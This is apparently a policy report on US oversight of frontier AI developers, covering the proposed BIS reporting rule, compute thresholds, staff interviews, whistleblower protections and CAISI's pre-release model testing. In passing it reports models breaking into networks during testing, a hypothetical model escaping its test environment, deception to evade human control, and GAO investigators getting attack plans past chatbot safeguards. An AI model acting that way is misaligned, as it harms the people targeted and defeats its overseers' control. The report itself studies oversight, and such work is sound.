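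The rule doesn't require companies to get permission to train. A company can start the day it sends its notice, and BIS can't delay the run while it reads the answers. This keeps the regulatory burden low, but BIS could learn about a run too late. For example, a company that decides on 16 April to train a model and finishes within a month doesn't have to send its notice until 15 July. If BIS sends questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, about three months after the run ended.

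Frontier developers usually plan their largest training runs far enough ahead that the six-month look-ahead would probably have covered most of them. For the rest, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule.

### Working out the thresholds

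A company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Two of the six operations go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. This gives a simple formula:

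training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula uses "active" parameters because many large models use only some of their weights on each token. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as BIS's rule does.

A model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20 percent above the line. Other illustrative combinations come out as follows:

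| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The company in the first row could avoid reporting by using a fifth less data, which might make its model only slightly worse. Any fixed threshold has this problem, but it matters more when only a handful of companies are near it.

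The threshold for clusters is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can do about 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. But BIS didn't specify a precision. At 8-bit precision the same chip is about twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough.

Real training runs well below the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the line does 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second:

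10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster at the reporting threshold for clusters can complete a training run at the threshold for runs in about a month. A cluster half as fast would take 58 days, and its owner would have to report the run but not the cluster. Machines count as one cluster only if they are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. A company that spread its training over several sites with slower links might therefore avoid reporting a cluster, but it would still have to report the run.

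BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Its threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations, which the same cluster would reach in about 42 minutes. Many more organisations could afford such a run, so the survey might have gone to quite different respondents.

BIS based its judgement that hardly any models passed the 10^26-operation threshold on a list the research group Epoch AI published in April 2024, which is now badly out of date. The number of such models must have grown, since a single cluster at the rule's reporting threshold can finish a dozen training runs of that size in a year. Outsiders can't give an exact figure because developers often keep their training compute secret, and the rule that would have made them report it to BIS never took effect.

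### What training compute misses

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that some models that use a great deal of compute pose little threat, while others that use less pose far more. It wanted BIS to base the threshold on performance instead. Draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) similarly recommended judging risk by what a model can do.

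The objection has probably grown stronger since. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each answer, which can improve results without more training.

A performance threshold can't give BIS six months' notice, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company does know how many chips it has set aside and for how many weeks, so it can estimate compute in advance. BIS could sensibly use compute to decide which companies have to file, then use test results to decide how much to ask them. The proposed rule allowed this, because BIS would write the questions after receiving each notice.

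The definition of training leaves another gap. BIS defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training (the long first stage) and the fine-tuning that follows. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above the reporting threshold of 10^26, but if each process counts as a separate run, the company has nothing to report. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute. The simplest fix would have been to apply the threshold to the total compute used to train a model.

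The Center for Data Innovation also worried that it can be hard to say who owns or possesses a model in open-source projects. This matters less for models above the threshold, since few loose groups of volunteers can afford 10^26 operations. But large companies also release open models. BIS could easily find out who trained these, but asking who possesses the weights would be nearly pointless once anyone can download them.

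### What the rule would have cost, and what companies asked for

BIS estimated that the rule would take 5,000 burden hours a year in total. CCIA divided this among 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, and said the resulting 333 hours each "vastly underestimates" the work, but it didn't give its own figure. Even if the true total were ten times higher, each company would spend about 3,330 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. A company that can buy 100,000 chips can pay for that much work, although some of the hours would come from the few people who run its training and security.

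The rule would also have created a lot of work for BIS, as CCIA pointed out. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly could produce 60 sets of answers a year, most of them arriving in the weeks after the same four dates. The proposal did not estimate how many staff BIS would need to read them.

Many industry commenters asked for fewer reports. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted twice-yearly reports, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and steps to keep the answers secure. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked for reports twice a year or annually. SIIA was particularly concerned about start-ups, though BIS expected the rule to reach only "well-resourced technology companies". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports.

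Reporting twice a year would roughly halve the work, but with a six-month look-ahead, each planned run would appear in only one notice before it started. If a company planned a run just after filing, BIS might not hear about it for six months. Annual reports would be much worse, because half of each year would fall outside the look-ahead. The Chamber's proposal would have needed a twelve-month look-ahead, and few developers could say with much confidence what they will be training in a year. Anthropic's request seems reasonable, provided companies also had to report major changes of plan between notices.

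OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Standard questions are easier to prepare for and let BIS compare companies, but a strict limit would stop BIS from asking new questions to follow up on an odd answer. OpenAI also asked BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. BIS also runs export controls, so a developer would have less reason to answer narrowly if it knew that BIS couldn't use its answers in a licensing dispute. But this limit might also stop officials from acting on a report that someone had stolen a company's model weights.

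CCIA objected to the use of email. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, but the draft had companies email their notices and left the method for filing the detailed answers to later instructions. CCIA asked for a more secure way to file, for published security procedures, and for a clear exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS should have readily accepted the request for secure filing, because some of the answers would describe exactly how each company guards its weights.

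Other groups thought the rule didn't go far enough. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He asked for fuller quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-teaming, and for a registry of large collections of chips. Chaudhry and IAPS also both wanted a way for companies' staff to report directly to the government.

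### Whether section 705 allows only a snapshot

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, went further than the industry and asked BIS to withdraw the rule on legal grounds. It argued that the DPA is an emergency law, that AI is not an emergency, and that BIS had no right to impose "ongoing and indefinite" reporting.

Past surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give the rule's legal basis some support. But most of them were one-off, and an indefinite duty to report doesn't look much like the "industry studies" that section 705 mentions. BIS played down the difference when it announced the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), in which Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the new reports would "build on BIS's long history" of industrial base surveys.

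The wording of section 705 doesn't limit BIS to one-time requests for information, and it sets no limit on how often the government may ask. It allows the government to act by regulation and to make companies keep records, both of which usually create lasting duties. The power also "includes" gathering information for industry studies, so studies are only one permitted use.

Bullock, who reached the same conclusion, added that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes other than defence production. They used it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to block Chinese companies from acquiring US semiconductor firms. He also quoted *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper that James Baker, the former military appeals judge, wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Baker called section 705 "clearly written"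 and its authority "strong", but he expected "challenge and controversy" if the government used it on AI companies.

The claim that the DPA is only for emergencies is also weak. The Act refers to meeting defence requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation itself complained to Congress, in its *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024), that the statute's broad definition of national defence "leaves it vulnerable to abuse". This breadth is a reason for Congress to narrow the law, but it also suggests the current law is broad enough to cover the rule.

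*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, makes a better legal case by focusing on the purpose of the reports. Mehra reads the Act as a law for securing goods and services the country needs for defence, so information collected under section 705 must serve that purpose. AI isn't in short supply, and Biden's order discussed discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as well as security. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between a presidential order and the purpose of the statute behind it.

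BIS had an answer to much of this. Bias hardly appears in the proposed rule, which uses the word "discriminatory" only in its definition of red-teaming. BIS argued instead that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software already use AI models, so the government needs to know whether suitable models will be available, how reliable they are, whether an enemy could sabotage them, and what an enemy could do with them. Most of the rule is fairly directly connected to defence. The connection is weakest for the open-ended fourth topic, and a company would probably have had its best chance in court by challenging a particular question under it.

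Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. This rule seems too small for that. Spending 5,000 hours a year on compliance would cost the companies about $289,000 in total, at the $57.78 an hour that BIS used in its 2025 estimate. Mehra worries that compliance could delay products, which would cost far more, but the rule didn't require anyone to wait for BIS before training or releasing a model.

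Mehra accepts that the president could use the DPA for AI if an order had a concrete connection to national defence, addressed specific threats and imposed measures tied to real defence needs. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to President Trump if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such disclosures would cover much of what BIS wanted to ask.

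The courts never had to settle the dispute. Bullock thought a lawsuit would probably have to come from a developer covered by the rule, and none of the covered developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

Bullock had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) called this "a critical first step". The comment period on the reporting rule had closed on 11 October 2024, so BIS had just over three months to finish the rule before the revocation.

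BIS did not issue a final rule, and it's unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. Whether it did makes little difference to companies, because a proposed rule doesn't bind anyone. If BIS had finished the rule in time, the new administration would have had to repeal it separately from revoking the order. In the meantime, the administration could have stopped sending questions, which would have left companies with little to do except send a short email each quarter.

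BIS could propose the rule again without another executive order on AI. The proposed rule cited the DPA, Executive Order 13603 and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as its authority, and only the last has been revoked. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, still delegates the section 705 power to the Commerce Department. BIS had planned to use its standing clearance for industrial base surveys, which doesn't depend on Biden's order either. But BIS took its definition of a dual-use foundation model, its main thresholds and its list of topics from the revoked order, so it would need a new justification for all of these.

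Issuing a new proposal, with another 30 days for comments, would be safer than finalising the 2024 text. The comments on that text and BIS's estimate of how many companies it would cover are more than two years old. A company that sued could fairly argue that BIS had based the rule on outdated information about the industry.

BIS could also send known developers the same questionnaire every quarter without issuing a rule. It could start sooner and improve the questions after each round. But as with the 2024 survey, it would miss any company it didn't already know about, whereas a rule would require such a company to identify itself.

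Either way, BIS would need the White House's support, since OMB reviews significant rules and clears surveys. The administration revoked Biden's order, but its task force has since told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so it might accept a narrower version that followed Mehra's advice and mainly covered stolen weights, foreign attacks and dangerous cyber capabilities. BIS would learn less about other risks, but it would have a stronger case in court.

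Congress could settle the legal question by explicitly authorising the reports, as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The pending DPA Modernization Act would be an obvious place to do so. If Congress instead lets section 705 expire on 11 December 2026, quarterly reporting would be harder to sustain than a single survey, because a company that had filed a notice on 15 October could argue that it no longer had to file the next one on 15 January.

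## Interviews with laboratory staff and a channel for their concerns

Under the quarterly rule proposed in 2024, BIS would have learned what each company chose to put in its answers. Lawyers and managers normally approve such answers, and few of them will have run the experiments. Several groups that commented on the rule therefore also wanted BIS to interview the researchers regularly and give them a way to report concerns on their own.

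Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked for five additions:

- Quarterly interviews with employees, whom BIS would pick from a staff roster so as to cover several teams.
- An address at BIS where employees could report risks, or misleading statements in their company's reports.
- Forecasts of when the company expected that it, or anyone else, would build models with certain dangerous capabilities.
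- A short summary form that non-experts could read.
- Notice within five days of any major capability gain with imminent implications for national defence.

Palisade wanted the reporting address to accept anonymous reports, and wanted companies barred from punishing anyone who used it. It thought anonymity would be worth having even if BIS couldn't arrange the protection from punishment. Companies would also have to confirm to BIS that their staff knew about the address and that no confidentiality agreement would stop them from using it. Confirming this would take a company almost no effort, and would make it hard for the company to enforce such an agreement afterwards.

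The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for a similar voluntary channel but wanted it open to third parties too, which would presumably include outside testers. Chaudhry (2024) explained why company reports might not be enough in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, his comment for the Future of Life Institute. A company might mislead BIS on purpose, and employees who objected internally might fear reprisals. Researchers also disagree in good faith about what a test result means, and a company may prefer the interpretation that suits its plans. This last reason is probably the best one for a staff channel, because it applies even when a company isn't trying to mislead BIS.

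### What officials would ask

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular interviews, for example monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. It suggests that the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) or the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could run them. Wasil and another group of co-authors described the method in a companion paper, *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Through Semi-Structured Interviews*. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares questions but can also follow up on the answers.

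Officials would ask employees which of the AI's capabilities are most impressive and which worry them most on national security grounds. They would also ask how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and about the company's safety plans and culture.

These questions cover a gap that Wasil and colleagues found in Biden's reporting requirements. A company had to report the results of safety tests, but it had no duty to tell anyone about a dangerous ability its researchers noticed during ordinary work. Researchers also know about models that the public has never seen. According to Leicht's *Send Them In*, a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally on mathematics problems. Regular interviews would have given officials a chance to hear about that model sooner.

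Researchers at these companies are willing to give interviews, at least to other researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people including seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers first explained how they would protect participants' anonymity and asked for consent. They then asked whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would make decisions about deployment, and what limits regulators might set. Participants had volunteered and had little to fear from the interviewers, so a government official would probably get more guarded answers.

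The UK's AI Security Institute also interviewed experts for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), which covers the barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive work. That was research rather than oversight, but it shows that a small government body can run such a programme. Nvidia interviews its own engineering teams, and wrote in its safety framework that these interviews, alongside its formal model evaluations, reveal "early warning signs of risks" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

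### What a small programme would cost

The following figures are an illustration, not anyone's official estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Suppose BIS interviews six people at each of them every quarter, and two officials each spend five hours on every interview, including preparation, notes and follow-up:

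5 companies × 6 interviews × 4 quarters = 120 interviews a year

120 interviews × 2 officials × 5 hours = 1,200 hours a year

A full-time official works about 1,800 hours a year after leave, so this is about two-thirds of one post. Six interviews a month at each company would take 3,600 hours, or two posts.

If each interview takes three hours of the employee's time and three of a lawyer's, the quarterly programme would take 144 hours a year at each company, or 720 hours across all five. BIS estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year. The interviews would interrupt the researchers companies least want to disturb, but each researcher would lose less than half a day.

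Six interviews a quarter are enough to learn what many people at a company know. Suppose the roster lists 300 researchers and 30 of them know about a problem. If BIS picks six at random each quarter, it has a 47 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 30 in a quarter and a more than 90 percent chance over a year. If only three people know, the chance is about 6 percent in a quarter and a little more than 20 percent in a year. BIS could improve these odds by choosing people from the teams most likely to know. It would still often miss a secret that only a few people share unless one of them came forward, so the reporting address is useful even with regular interviews.

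### Forecasts, summary forms and urgent notices

Palisade's forecasts would cover capabilities from Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Defence planners could use an estimated date for any of these, though the companies might not be good at predicting them.

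The Pentagon has paid AI companies for similar forecasts under contract. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the contracts describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and being able to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this claim dubious. She pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during testing.

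BIS could find out who is right by scoring forecasts against what happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) dealt mainly with how often companies should report, and as part of that suggested checking how accurately they predicted their own plans for the next six months. BIS could do the same for capabilities if it asked for a probability and a date. If a company gave a 20 percent chance that its models would pass a certain cyber test by June, and they passed in February, officials would have reason to trust its next forecast less. BIS would need several rounds of forecasts before the scores meant much.

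The summary form would be for officials who don't have time to read the full answers or can't follow them. It would highlight the most important information for defence. But each company would write its own summary, so someone at BIS would still have to compare it with the full report.

The five-day notice would cover discoveries that companies make between quarterly filings. Chaudhry wanted notice of unforeseen behaviour within a week of its discovery, and MIRI wanted significant unanticipated developments reported outside the normal schedule.

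Chaudhry's trigger covers dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect from a company's planned activities, so a company that had expected its new model to be dangerous would have nothing to report. Palisade's would cover an expected danger too, as long as the improvement was major and its implications imminent. That makes it the better test for an agency that needs to act, but lawyers could spend more than five days disputing whether an improvement was "major". BIS would do better to name particular test results that trigger the reporting deadline.

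PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 25 June, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities.

### What section 705 could compel

While section 705 is in force, BIS could compel most of what Palisade asked for, as long as its questions were connected to national defence.

| Proposal | Could BIS compel it under section 705? |
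|---|---|
| Interviews | Yes, by subpoena and under oath |
| Staff roster | Probably, as a company record |
| Summary form | Yes, as a report |
| Capability forecasts | Yes, though not candid ones |
| Notice within five days | Yes, but it would need a regulation |
| Tips from concerned staff | No, they depend on the employee |
| Ban on retaliation | Doubtful without a new law |

Voluntary interviews would often work better than subpoenas. An employee under oath, with a lawyer present, will answer only the question asked, but might say much more in an informal conversation. Companies could agree to let their staff speak and waive confidentiality agreements for these interviews, and BIS could reserve subpoenas for companies that refused. Some employees might prefer a subpoena because they could then tell their employer they had no choice.

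Voluntary interviews would not depend on section 705, so BIS could continue them if Congress let the section lapse on 11 December 2026. The Paperwork Reduction Act would still apply. OMB's regulations don't count employees separately from their company when they act within the scope of their jobs, so 120 interviews at five companies could count as only five respondents. But BIS may not be able to rely on that count, because it would be questioning most of the industry and because an employee who criticises the company's safety culture may not be acting within the scope of the job. The safest course would be to get the standard questions approved as part of an industrial base survey. Unscripted follow-up questions that clarify the answers don't need separate approval.

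### Whether staff would speak freely

A company could coach its employees before every interview. Palisade's roster makes this harder, because BIS chooses whom to interview and can put the same question to people on different teams. If six employees describe a safety test in the same words, the officials will know that someone prepared them. They can also compare the answers with the company's written reports. Knowingly lying to a federal official about something material is a crime even without an oath, though coached employees can still leave things out.

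Companies would also worry about trade secrets, since a researcher can give away a valuable training method in one sentence. Officials can reduce this risk by asking what a model does rather than how the company built it. They would still need to store their interview notes securely. METR's *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements* (2024) recommended end-to-end encryption of emails and strict access controls for the information that companies sent to BIS. Encryption would matter even more for an employee's message, because an ordinary email shows who sent it.

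The roster is sensitive because rivals looking for people to hire would want it as much as foreign spies would. BIS could ask for a numbered list of roles without names, choose six numbers, and learn only those six people's identities.

Fear of retaliation is harder to deal with. If BIS interviews six people in March and asks the company an awkward question in April, managers can guess who talked. Routine interviews give staff some protection, because an employee whom BIS has picked at random didn't approach it in secret. BIS could also wait before following up, or put the same question to all five companies. Neither precaution would help much if only one person could have known the answer.

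A frank answer helps only if the official understands it. Wasil and colleagues describe how a government staff member might receive a serious warning and not know whom to tell, or pass it to a senior official who dismisses it for lack of background knowledge. They thought an official could easily miss the danger in a model that speeds up AI research, because faster research sounds like good news. They recommended at least one hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, and suggested adding such staff to existing lines at CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI.

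BIS would need people with the same skills for its interviews, probably technical experts on loan from CAISI or hired at higher pay under section 703. It would also need to decide in advance who should be told about a serious warning. IAPS asked BIS to set criteria for sharing critical information with other bodies, and suggested tagging reports by issue so that they reach the right people. These steps would speed up sharing, but each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

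Another problem with using experts is that many have friends at the companies. Information already reaches the government through such friendships. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris, who runs the consultancy Gladstone AI, said that conversations with friends at frontier labs had helped shape his firm's views. The firm later briefed officials as senior as cabinet secretaries. Its briefings reached people who might not otherwise have heard the warning, but the warning drew partly on one person's circle of friends. An official who relies on such contacts may hear only from people who share the official's worries, or may be lenient with a company where they hope to work. Selecting interviewees at random would help with the first problem. BIS could limit the second by regularly changing the pairs of interviewers and restricting officials' moves to companies they had monitored.

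### Experience from nuclear regulation

Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear safety and aviation as fields where regulators already interview staff, based on guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration. The guidance shows that interviews are an ordinary part of inspection, but not how often they uncover a problem.

The NRC has failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and plant staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. The NRC missed the problem even though it had inspectors based at the plant and regular access to people who had seen the signs.

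The NRC also has advantages that BIS would lack. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, so its owner has a strong reason to cooperate. Federal law specifically protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, and the NRC can fine a company that punishes them. An AI researcher who speaks to BIS has no equivalent law to rely on.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers in 2026

The dispute that drew most attention to the subject began in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, while the law offered him little protection. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind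 then signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, when many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and her former colleagues may be cautious about speaking up either way.

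No single federal law covers whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but not employees of private companies. Other federal laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

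The law is clearer if a company has lied to BIS, because it is a crime to punish someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. An employee who told a BIS enforcement agent that a quarterly notice was false would therefore have some protection. Compulsory reporting turns some deceptions into offences, so it could help protect staff who disclose them even without a whistleblower law.

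California's SB 53 is specifically for AI workers, but it protects warnings about dangers to the public only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law protects. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify, although random interviews are meant to reach such people.

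New York's general whistleblower law is broader than most states' because it can protect workers even when what they report isn't a violation of law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warned companies to expect more complaints and investigations. The portal is close to what Palisade wanted from BIS, and James could invite complaints under powers she already had. But she enforces only state law and some federal law, so she may be able to do little about dangerous conduct that violates neither.

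The main proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true. Companies couldn't use contracts signed beforehand to force disputes into private arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward, unlike the scheme for reporting securities fraud.

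Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

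The defence bill is probably the proposal's best remaining chance of passing this year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to the bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and Grassley, a Republican, will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee when the new Democratic majority takes over. Democrats have promised more oversight of AI companies and may well take up the proposal, since it already has support from both parties. Until some version passes, BIS could open a reporting address but couldn't promise people who use it that they would keep their jobs.

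## Testing models before release by agreement

Officials can test a model to see for themselves what it can do, rather than relying on interviews with the developer's staff. Since 2024, the Commerce Department has tested unreleased models under agreements with developers, who are not legally required to provide them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly writes voluntary technical standards for companies.

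### How Commerce got access

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Both had reason to agree because they had already promised the Biden White House that they would develop AI safely, and because government testers may know about threats that company staff aren't cleared to read about.

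The agreements outlasted Biden's executive order. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and the two companies renegotiated their terms to match its new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Like voluntary interviews, these agreements would survive a lapse of section 705.

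On the day CAISI announced the new agreements, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, asked whether the president could instead demand unreleased models. They quickly dismissed two laws, on economic emergencies and communications, and spent longer on the Defense Production Act (DPA). They read its information-gathering power as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and concluded that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly into any part of the Act.

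Section 705 probably comes closest to letting the government test a model without the developer's consent. A government lawyer could argue that running tests on a model is a way of inspecting a company's property, but a court might well disagree. BIS would have a much stronger legal case if it demanded the results of the company's own tests, as it apparently did in 2024. Agreements therefore let the government run tests that it may not have the power to compel.

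### What a test involves

A company gives the evaluators access to its model, often over a remote connection so that the weights stay on the company's computers. The evaluators set the model a series of tasks, count how many it completes, and run the same tasks on older models for comparison. They then tell the company what they found, and the company can choose whether to fix any problems before release.

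Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST (2026). A model on sale will usually refuse to help with a weapon, which shows that its safeguards work but not what it can do without them. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model if they stole it or found a way around its refusals. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

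In December 2024, the US institute and its British counterpart published a full account of their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. The US evaluators tested the model on 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. It solved 18 (45 percent), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35 percent).

That result suggested steady progress rather than a sudden jump, but the evidence was weak. With only 40 challenges, a difference of four could partly be luck, and any of the models might have seen solutions during training because the challenges were public. The two institutes had little time and treated their findings as preliminary.

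Later cyber tests are more demanding. Ball and Frazier describe how the UK institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in spring 2026. Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step corporate network attack that would take people 20 hours.

An attack with many steps tests reliability as well as skill, because the model has to get through all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the steps are independent and the model can't retry:

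chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)^32

A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time will finish the whole attack in about 19 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will finish in about 72 percent. A small improvement between two models can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works, which is a good reason to test each major model and not only the first in a series.

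Officials do not need an agreement to test a model that is already on sale. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that in spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or otherwise activated safeguards, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

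The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results couldn't show which chatbot was safest. Its test also came too late to prevent anything, since millions of people already had access to these products. But it did publish its findings, withholding its prompts and leaving individual chatbots unnamed in the detailed results so it could warn the public without giving instructions to attackers.

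### What CAISI can afford

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). That would pay for 40 employees if each cost $250,000 a year with overheads, with nothing left for computing. CAISI presumably employs fewer, and it has also lost staff.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release, including some models that were still unreleased. That is about two evaluations a month since the first agreements in August 2024. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have received around $17 million over that period, so even if it had spent all of it on these tests, each would have cost a little over $400,000 on average. BIS expected its microelectronics survey to cost about three times as much as one test. A small agency can clearly afford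 this kind of testing, though the figures don't show how thorough each test was.

Leadership has been a bigger problem. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its agreements predate the change.

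CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations too. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that someone had directed the centre to stop. It can still tell companies and other agencies what it finds, but outsiders can no longer check whether it asks sensible questions or whether a company has ignored a bad result.

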